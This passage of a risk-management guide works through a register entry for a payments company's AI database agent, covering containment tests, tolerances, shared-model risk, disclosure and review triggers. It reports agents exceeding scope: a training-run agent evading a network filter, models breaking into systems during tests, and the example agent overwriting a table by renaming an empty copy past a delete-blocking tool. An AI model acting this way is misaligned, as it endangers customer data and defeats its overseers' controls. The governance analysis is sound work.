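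The conditions for restarting matter as much as the pause. In early August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls, which implies that the work could resume once it met them. In late September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter, OpenAI announced a much wider pause. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. An auditor would find this second condition harder to check, because it depends on the company's confidence rather than on a list of controls.

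The payments company writes down its condition for restarting the agent in advance. If it stops the agent after an occurrence, the agent stays off until the team has found the cause, closed the route and repeated the 100 attempts with no more than two successes. Doyle also keeps enough database administrators to do the urgent maintenance by hand, because without them she would be under pressure to restart the agent early.

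### Appetite and tolerance

Before anyone can accept the remaining risk, the company has to decide how much is acceptable. The board adopts this appetite statement:

> We will use AI agents to maintain our systems where they save time or money. We expect them to try to exceed their limits occasionally, but we will take very little risk that they lose or expose customer records.

Managers turn it into a tolerance for the database agent:

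> The chance that the agent loses or exposes a customer record through containment failure or misuse, as estimated from logged attempts and the latest containment test, must stay below 5% a year.

The board could have written that it had "no appetite" for such losses, but organizations that say this usually still accept some risk. In one of NIST's examples, a chief executive has "no appetite" for any risk from a software flaw that has a patch. Senior managers then set a deadline of 120 days for applying patches, or 14 days for critical ones. These deadlines may be sensible, but they let the company carry the risk for up to four months.

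Today's 18% is well outside the tolerance, while the expected 4% would be only just inside it. If the company logs four attempts next year and averages them with its starting estimate of two, it should expect three a year, and the chance rises to 5.8%. The comparison with the tolerance also relies on the central estimate from the containment test. If the share of attempts that get through were really 7%, the highest figure consistent with two successes in 100, the chance would be 13%. Greater certainty would require a much longer test, so the company reports the uncertainty to the board instead.

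### Who may accept what remains

NIST observes that many notorious cyber incidents happened after lower-level managers accepted serious risks without senior leaders knowing. It recommends that companies specify which roles may approve a decision, with more oversight as the potential impact rises. The payments company uses these limits:

| Remaining risk | Who may accept it | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
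| Impact 1 to 3, within tolerance | Risk owner, with the chief risk officer's written opinion | 12 months |
| Impact 1 to 3, outside tolerance | Chief executive, with a dated plan to bring it within tolerance | 90 days |
| Impact 4 or 5, whatever the likelihood | The board's risk committee | 6 months |

Doyle cannot accept entry 14 while it is outside tolerance, so the chief executive signs for it on 6 October 2026, and Hall changes the status to "accepted until 4 January 2027, pending containment test". Doyle may sign once the test puts the risk within tolerance. The leak of the whole cardholder table goes to the risk committee even though its likelihood rating is 1.

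If the work is late, the chief executive needs the risk committee's approval to sign for another 90 days. Without this rule, repeated extensions could keep the company outside its tolerance for years.

Signing to accept a risk does not override the law. NIST gives the example of a manager who wrongly treats unencrypted pharmacy records on a laptop as an acceptable risk. The company can accept its own losses, but not those of cardholders who have not agreed to them. Anyone who signs for entry 14 should therefore have to read the row on harm to others and confirm that Webb can warn those people quickly.

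### Agents that share a model

Each agent may be within its tolerance while the company as a whole is not. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and each has a 2% chance of a containment failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. The board should therefore expect a failure in most years, even if each agent's manager reports that one is unlikely.

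However, the agents may not fail independently. If they all run on the same model, a bad update or a newly discovered way to manipulate the model could affect them all on the same day.

| Source of each agent's 2% risk | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 40 fail together | Average failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 55% | Practically zero | 0.8 |
| Half separate, half the shared model | 34% | 1% | 0.8 |
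| The shared model only | 2% | 2% | 0.8 |

If each failure cost $1 million, the expected annual loss would be $800,000 in all three rows. With separate causes, the company would have less than a 1% chance of losing $4 million or more in a year. If the shared model were the only cause, the company would have a 2% chance of losing $40 million. The 40 entries add up to the same total in both cases, so the board cannot tell from the total which case applies to its company.

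Quinn and colleagues note that the combined risk is not necessarily the sum of the separate analyses. But one method they suggest for merging similar risks would make the problem worse here. It takes the lowest value as the best case, the highest as the worst case, and the average of the others as the most likely. With 40 agents at 2%, all three figures are 2%, so the merged entry would also show 2%. That is the figure for a typical agent, and it would be the same however many agents there were.

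It is better to give the shared model its own entry. Its owner lists every agent that depends on the model and estimates the loss if all of them fail together. The company then removes that part of the likelihood from the individual entries to avoid counting the risk twice. The same applies to a shared login service or a widely used tool. Quinn and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to deal with such shared risks centrally. A central owner could, for example, keep a second model ready or update the agents in stages.

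Insurance may be least dependable when one AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. According to Claims Journal, some in the industry are discussing exclusions for such events.

### What the board should see

The board doesn't need the event tree or the list of firewall rules. It needs to know how large the risk is, whether it is within the limits the board has set, and what decision is needed. Quinn and colleagues caution against assuming that leaders want a single number from a model, and their sample risk profile shows the previous, current and residual assessments side by side. Hall's page for entry 14 contains the following:

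| Item | What the board reads |
|---|---|
| Current risk | Rating 9; 18% chance a year; expected annual loss $340,000, plausibly $34,000 to $3.4 million |
| Bad year | $2.4 million or more in one year out of 20 |
| Worst case | Leak of the whole cardholder table; over $50 million; likelihood very uncertain |
| Harm to others | Several thousand people's data exposed, or many merchants unable to take payments for hours |
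| Expected after the response | Rating 6; 4% chance a year; expected annual loss $27,000; not yet tested |
| Tolerance | Below 5% a year; currently outside |
| Shared causes | Other systems that use the same supplier's model |
| Decisions | Fund $150,000 a year; accept or reject the worst case for six months |

The words "not yet tested" matter because readers tend to remember the lower figure.

Quinn and colleagues advise listed companies that disclose risks quarterly to update their registers at least as often. Once a measurement shows that a risk has exceeded its tolerance, they recommend reporting it separately, without waiting for the next quarter. At the payments company, any occurrence of entry 14 goes to the chair of the risk committee on the day the team confirms it.

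Directors also have a personal reason to ask questions. National Law Review warns that shareholders could sue on the company's behalf if a board failed to demand adequate AI governance before deployment. It also advises companies to treat governance documents as future court exhibits. A register entry that shows a known risk, a funded response and a dated test would probably serve the company better in court than a blank one, though some managers may respond to this advice by writing less down.

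### When a listed company must consider disclosure

Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in their annual reports. A risk is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* reports that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

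If the payments company were listed, an expected annual loss of $340,000 would probably not be material by itself. A leak of the cardholder table might be, because the company could lose customers as well as money. Webb should therefore consider the worst case and the shared causes as well as the average. White & Case notes that the risk section has to be current on the filing date, not just at the end of the financial year, so she should also consider events up to that date.

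If the agent has already exposed customer records, a statement that it "could" expose them may mislead investors. White & Case reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has signalled that it may bring fewer cases over such hypothetical statements, but shareholders can still sue. Hall gives Webb the list of occurrences before each filing so that she can check every "could" and "may" against it.

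A serious incident can also require a separate announcement. SEC rules adopted in 2023 require a company to decide without unreasonable delay whether a cybersecurity incident is material and, if it is, to report it within four business days of that decision. Webb therefore has to hear about an incident at the same time as the risk committee's chair, even if the team doesn't yet know how many records the agent reached.

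## Reviewing the entry on schedule and after changes

The payments company needs scheduled dates for reviewing entry 14 and a list of changes that require an earlier review. If the supplier installed a different model tonight, the board's page for the entry would still show "18% chance a year" tomorrow, although nobody would have any grounds for that number.

### Monitoring, testing and reassessment

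People use "review" for three activities that are useful for finding different problems. Monitoring is watching what the agent does. Colin Marsh's team monitors it around the clock, producing alerts and a count of its attempts to leave its scope. Testing is trying to get past a safeguard to see whether it works, as in the test of 100 out-of-scope attempts. Reassessment is deciding whether the score, response, owner and acceptance still hold, given the results of monitoring and testing. Denise Hall prepares the reassessment, which ends with a signature even if nothing in the entry changes.

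Six months without a logged attempt could mean the agent has behaved well or the logging has stopped. The log would look the same in either case, so once a week Marsh's team makes a fake attempt from the agent's account and checks that it was recorded.

A reassessment can also take place while a safeguard is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off in these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models, in February 2026, about nine months into that period. Reviewers need to test a safeguard as well as reason about it.

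### What changes between reviews

A column in Gulf News describes a hypothetical agent that recommends exceptions to purchasing rules for a person to approve. The company tests the agent's safeguards in that role, and later someone gives it another tool or lets it approve certain exceptions itself. The test result still holds for the agent as tested, but a director who sees a green mark will assume it covers the agent now in use. The column also cites a survey of more than 800 leaders in IT and in governance, risk and compliance, of whom only 34% said their organisation keeps a formal inventory of AI models. The writer's own side commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But a company without such an inventory can't know which test results a new model has invalidated.

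Narayanan and Nagaraj find the same weakness in financial firms' model inventories. These inventories rely on a model staying the same until somebody at the firm changes it, but the supplier may also change it. An engineer can also change the agent's purpose by editing its instructions, and the firm's change procedures may not cover such edits.

Outside reviews also go out of date. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that this section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also notes that both the report and the review cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither can be used to assess the newer Mythos Preview.

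The longer the interval between reviews, the more can change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
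| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

Anthropic's models fit the faster trend. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours, eight times as long.

These figures measure capability, and the risk in entry 14 may not follow it, just as cheating did not clearly follow capability in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A more capable model could be better at getting past the permissions but try to do so less often. The database agent's model also changes all at once when the supplier replaces it, rather than gradually. If the company relied on quarterly reviews alone, the agent would perform about 2,500 tasks on average before anyone assessed the new model, or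 about 10,000 with annual reviews.

Scheduled reviews are still necessary because some changes happen outside the company without triggering an alert. Khoo and colleagues point out that a filter trained on past tricks for manipulating a model may not recognise new ones. An unchanged filter can therefore become less effective over time.

Very short intervals can also lead to rushed testing. Anthropic's policy used to require an evaluation of its models every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to the policy's published history (Anthropic (2026)). A longer interval gives results more time to become outdated, so it makes sense only if major changes prompt an extra review.

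### The schedule and the triggers

Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to review their risks and controls at a regular cadence but do not suggest one. The payments company chooses its own:

| Level of risk | Monitoring | Tests of safeguards | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tolerance, or rated 15 or more | Live, with somebody on duty | Monthly | Monthly |
| Within tolerance and rated 5 to 12, or with an impact of 4 or 5 | Live alerts | Quarterly | Quarterly |
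| Within tolerance and rated 4 or less | Weekly look at the logs | Yearly | Yearly |

A signed acceptance can last longer than the interval between reassessments. For example, Janet Doyle may accept a risk within tolerance for 12 months, but Hall checks every quarter that her reasons still hold.

Quinn and colleagues also recommend looking each year for risks that the organisation can archive, and checking the archive for risks that have returned. If the company retired its agent, Hall could archive entry 14 once somebody had shown that the agent's account, keys and scheduled jobs were gone. She would need to reopen it if another team bought a similar agent.

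Other changes require a review straight away:

| Trigger | What the company does | Can the agent keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeats the containment test and replays old tasks | No |
| New tool or permission | Tests the routes it opens | Yes, without the new tool or permission |
| New instructions | Replays old tasks, and repeats the containment test if the agent may now do more | Yes, on the old instructions |
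| Wider autonomy, such as one approval step fewer | Scores the risk again and gets a signature | Yes, with the approval step in place |
| Blocked attempt | Reads the logs within one working day and looks for similar routes | Yes, unless the cause is unclear |
| Incident elsewhere with the same model | Checks within a week whether the same thing could happen here | Usually |
| Change of owner | Has the new owner read the entry and sign it within 30 days | Yes |

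Narayanan and Nagaraj are stricter about instructions. They treat any edit as a change of model, which requires a full set of tests. They also recommend storing a digital fingerprint of the approved instructions, comparing it with the current one each time the agent runs, and suspending the agent if the two differ. The comparison takes almost no effort, so the payments company adopts it. But repeating 100 attempts after a spelling correction would be excessive, and engineers would probably start saving up their edits to avoid it.

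An incident elsewhere is the hardest trigger to act on, because Hall's company depends on what others disclose. After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, US Representative Casar asked Anthropic for details, and a follow-up letter from his office lists questions it had not fully answered. They include which period, models and kinds of test Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones (there was a fourth), and what instructions the models had received. A customer would want the same answers. If the supplier won't give them, Hall can at least check whether her company has the same weakness, which in that case was a test environment with an open route to the internet.

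### Four key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurement that shows whether a risk is approaching or has passed its tolerance. Quinn and colleagues prefer indicators that give warning. For example, a rise in outsiders scanning the network may come before a breach, whereas an audit of logins can establish that one has happened.

| Indicator | Green | Amber: Hall investigates | Red: off-cycle review |
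|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attempts per 10,000 tasks, past 12 months | 1 or fewer | 1.5 | 2 or more |
| Successes in the latest test of 100 out-of-scope attempts | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| Time taken to stop the agent in an unannounced drill | Up to 2 minutes | 2 to 5 minutes | Over 5 minutes |
| Age of the latest containment test | Up to 90 days | 91 to 120 days | Over 120 days, or older than the current model |

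The limits for attempts come from the company's tolerance of less than a 5% chance of an occurrence a year. At 20,000 tasks a year, a rate of 1.5 attempts per 10,000 tasks means three attempts. Averaging that with the starting estimate of two gives 2.5 a year. If 2% of attempts succeed, the chance of an occurrence is 4.9%, and a fourth attempt would raise it above 5%. The limits for the containment test come from the same tolerance. At two attempts a year, two successes in 100 mean a 4% chance and three mean 5.8%.

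Even if the true rate is the 1 in 10,000 that the company assumes, chance alone will turn this indicator red in about one year out of seven. The company can accept these false alarms because a review takes only a few days. Counting by quarter would cause many more of them. A single attempt in 5,000 tasks is a rate of 2 per 10,000, so the indicator would be red in 39% of quarters even at the assumed rate.

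Narayanan and Nagaraj ran into a similar problem in their simulation. They propose comparing an agent's recent written reasoning with a baseline from approved runs, using at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents. When they set the threshold without allowing for the smaller number of recent runs, the comparison flagged roughly 90% of the riskiest agents that were behaving normally. People soon learn to ignore an alarm like that. They therefore propose setting the threshold with the same sample sizes as the live comparison, and responding in two steps. A person reads some of the agent's reasoning after a small departure from the baseline, and the agent is taken offline after a large or lasting one. The payments company's amber and red levels are based on this two-step response. The company does not use the reasoning measure because, as Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge, an agent's stated reasoning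 may not reflect why it acted.

The drill's five-minute limit is based on how often the agent starts a task, which is every 26 minutes on average. Stopping the agent within five minutes usually confines the damage to one task, but it won't save a table that the agent deletes in seconds, as happened at PocketOS.

The time since the last test is probably the most useful of these measurements, because it can turn red before anything has gone wrong. The count of attempts can be misleading because it also falls if people stop reporting them. If Paul Reeve's team were blamed for every blocked attempt, fewer would be logged.

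### What standards, laws and company policies require

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. Organisations that follow it must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes, and they must carry out internal audits. Top management must also review the whole management system, considering audit results, monitoring results and changes inside and outside the organisation. The standard sets no interval for any of these activities, but yearly visits from the certification body make it hard to plan intervals longer than a year.

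Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. It requires risk management to be continuous throughout the system's life, with regular and systematic review. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The database agent is probably outside both groups. If the payments company built an agent to judge whether people could repay a loan, it would have to follow Article 9.

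Illinois will also require independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the audits annually from 1 January 2028. They apply to large developers of the most advanced models, defined by annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of such models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

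The payments company trains no models, so the Illinois law places no duties on it. The law may cover the company's supplier, and from 2028 Hall can ask for the date and findings of the latest audit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic. Under the version of 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve each report, which must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous one. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed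 its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

The second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July, a gap of 30 days, which is the longest the policy allows. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Claude Opus 5 came out after that cut-off. Anybody using Opus 5 therefore had to rely on its system card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the Risk Report to raise its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A customer that uses Anthropic's models should treat a change like this as a reason to reopen its own entry, even if its agent has done nothing unusual.

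### An off-cycle review after a model change

The example now moves into 2027. In the December containment test, two of the 100 attempts succeeded and the one-table limit held. Hall entered the measured results, which lowered the rating to 6. Doyle signed for a risk of 4% a year on 14 December.

Early on 9 March, the supplier replaces the model without notice. The contract doesn't require notice, a gap Hall had recorded. Each answer from the supplier includes a version name. The new name doesn't match the one in the detail record, so the company's software disables the agent's account. Doyle's database administrators take over the urgent maintenance.

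Narayanan and Nagaraj would also suspend the agent until it passed its tests, with no exceptions for agents in their two riskier tiers. The review takes ten days, so a supplier that changed its model every two months would keep the agent off for about 60 days a year. Some suppliers let customers stay on a named version for a time, which would let Reeve's team test the new model while the old one kept running. Frances Webb adds this option to the terms she will ask for at the contract's renewal.

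Hall first works out which evidence depends on the model. Gail Tranter's backup test doesn't, and nor do the firewall rules, so those results stand. The company repeats four checks:

- A tester from outside the control owners' teams orders the agent to make 100 out-of-scope attempts on a copy of the system, as in December. (If a person typed the attempts, the result would be the same whatever the model.)
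- Reeve's team replays 2,000 old task requests, with a fake administrator password planted in a script.
- Marsh's team checks that it can still spot customer data in the agent's traffic to the supplier, since the new model may word or encode things differently.
- The security analyst on duty stops the agent during a task, without warning. It takes 3 minutes and 10 seconds.

Marsh's check finds no problem, but six of the 100 attempts succeed. The increase from two to six could be chance. The logs are stronger evidence that the new model behaves differently. In four of the six cases, the agent made an empty copy of a table and renamed it over the original. The tool that refuses to delete tables had allowed this, and the old model had never tried it. Irene Foss blocks this method, and two of the tester's next 100 attempts succeed.

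In the replay, the new model tries the planted password once. Hall leaves out the old model's logs and goes back to the starting estimate of two attempts in 20,000 tasks. She adds the replay's one attempt in 2,000 tasks, which makes three in 22,000, or about 2.7 attempts a year.

| | October 2026 | December 2026 | New model | New model after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
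| Attempts that get through | 10% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in a year | 18% | 4% | 15% | 5.3% |
| Expected annual loss | $340,000 | $27,000 | $112,000 | $37,000 |
| Rating | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Two successes in 100 are few enough for the agent to restart under the company's own rule, but 5.3% is above the 5% tolerance, so Doyle can't accept the risk and it goes to the chief executive. The limit applies even though Doyle could reasonably object that 0.3 percentage points means nothing when the attempt rate might be wrong by a factor of ten. If managers could waive the limit whenever a result came close, they would soon be arguing about 6%, and it takes only a few minutes to get the chief executive's signature.

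He signs on 19 March for 90 days, on condition that Reeve's team moves index rebuilding to ordinary scripts by 30 April. If that cuts the agent's attempts by even a tenth, the chance falls to 4.8%. The board's risk committee also has to review the risk of a leak of the whole cardholder table, because it accepted that risk in October based on the old model. The committee renews its acceptance for six months. The analyst then takes Doyle through the logs, and she restarts the agent.

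### The finished entry

The first twelve rows are the register's fields. The rest come from the risk detail record.

| Field | Entry 14 on 19 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 14, linked to item 61 in the cyber register |
| Priority | Moderate |
| Description | The database maintenance agent acts outside its authorised scope, through excessive rights or exposed passwords, and deletes or exposes customer records, which interrupts payments and harms customers and merchants |
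| Category | Operational risk |
| Likelihood | 3 (5.3% a year) |
| Impact | 3 (loss 3, harm to outsiders 3, legal breach 3) |
| Exposure | 9 ($37,000 a year, plausibly $3,000 to $270,000) |
| Response type | Mainly mitigate; also avoid, transfer and accept |
| Response cost | $150,000 a year |
| Response description | One table per task, no stored passwords, a tool that refuses to delete or overwrite tables, inspection of traffic to the supplier, invented records in tests, insurance towards the worst case |
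| Owner | Janet Doyle (backup: Martin Pugh) |
| Status | Outside tolerance; accepted by the chief executive until 17 June 2027; index rebuilding moves to scripts by 30 April |
| Version assessed | The supplier's model of 9 March, with the instructions and permissions in force on 19 March |
| Worst case | Leak of the whole cardholder table: over $50 million, impact 5, likelihood 1; accepted by the risk committee until 18 September 2027 |
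| Harm to others | Several thousand people's data exposed, or many merchants unable to take payments for hours; Frances Webb warns them |
| Indicators | Attempts 0.5 per 10,000 tasks (green); containment test 2 in 100 (amber); stop drill 3 minutes 10 seconds (amber); age of test under a week (green) |
| Reviews | Last on 19 March 2027, next on 19 April |

Hall keeps the December figures in the detail record beside the new ones, so a later reader can see that the 4% forecast held for one model but not the next.

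### What an auditor would ask

An internal auditor with an hour to spend on this entry could ask:

1. Which model, instructions and permissions is the agent using now, and do they match the version in the record?
2. Who ran the last containment test, and how did the two successful attempts get through?
3. Where does the figure of 2.7 attempts a year come from, and what would change it?
4. Can Marsh's team make a fake attempt while I watch, and show it to me in the log?
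5. Which triggers have occurred since the last review, and how long did the company take to act on each?
6. Did the people who accepted the risk have the authority to do so, and what happens on 17 June if the scripts are late?
7. If the agent reached a merchant's server this afternoon, whom would Webb telephone?

The auditor should ask Hall the first question and also check the answer in the system, since Hall may have an old version number. A good answer to the fifth question includes some triggers, because if a company with a busy agent reports none in a year, its staff probably haven't been looking for them.

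Neglected entries tend to have scores that never change, indicators that have always been green, and the same wording as last year. An unchanged score can still be correct, because each rating band covers a wide range. Entry 14 was rated 9 in both October and March, though its expected annual loss had fallen by almost nine-tenths. The auditor should therefore check the inputs for changes as well as the rating.

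Dates also reveal neglect. If all the reviews took place in the week before a committee meeting, people were probably updating the register for the committee. If the risk has been accepted for 90 days several times in a row with the same plan attached, nobody is carrying out the plan. If the register already shows the lower score but the boxes for measured results are empty, somebody has treated a forecast as a result.
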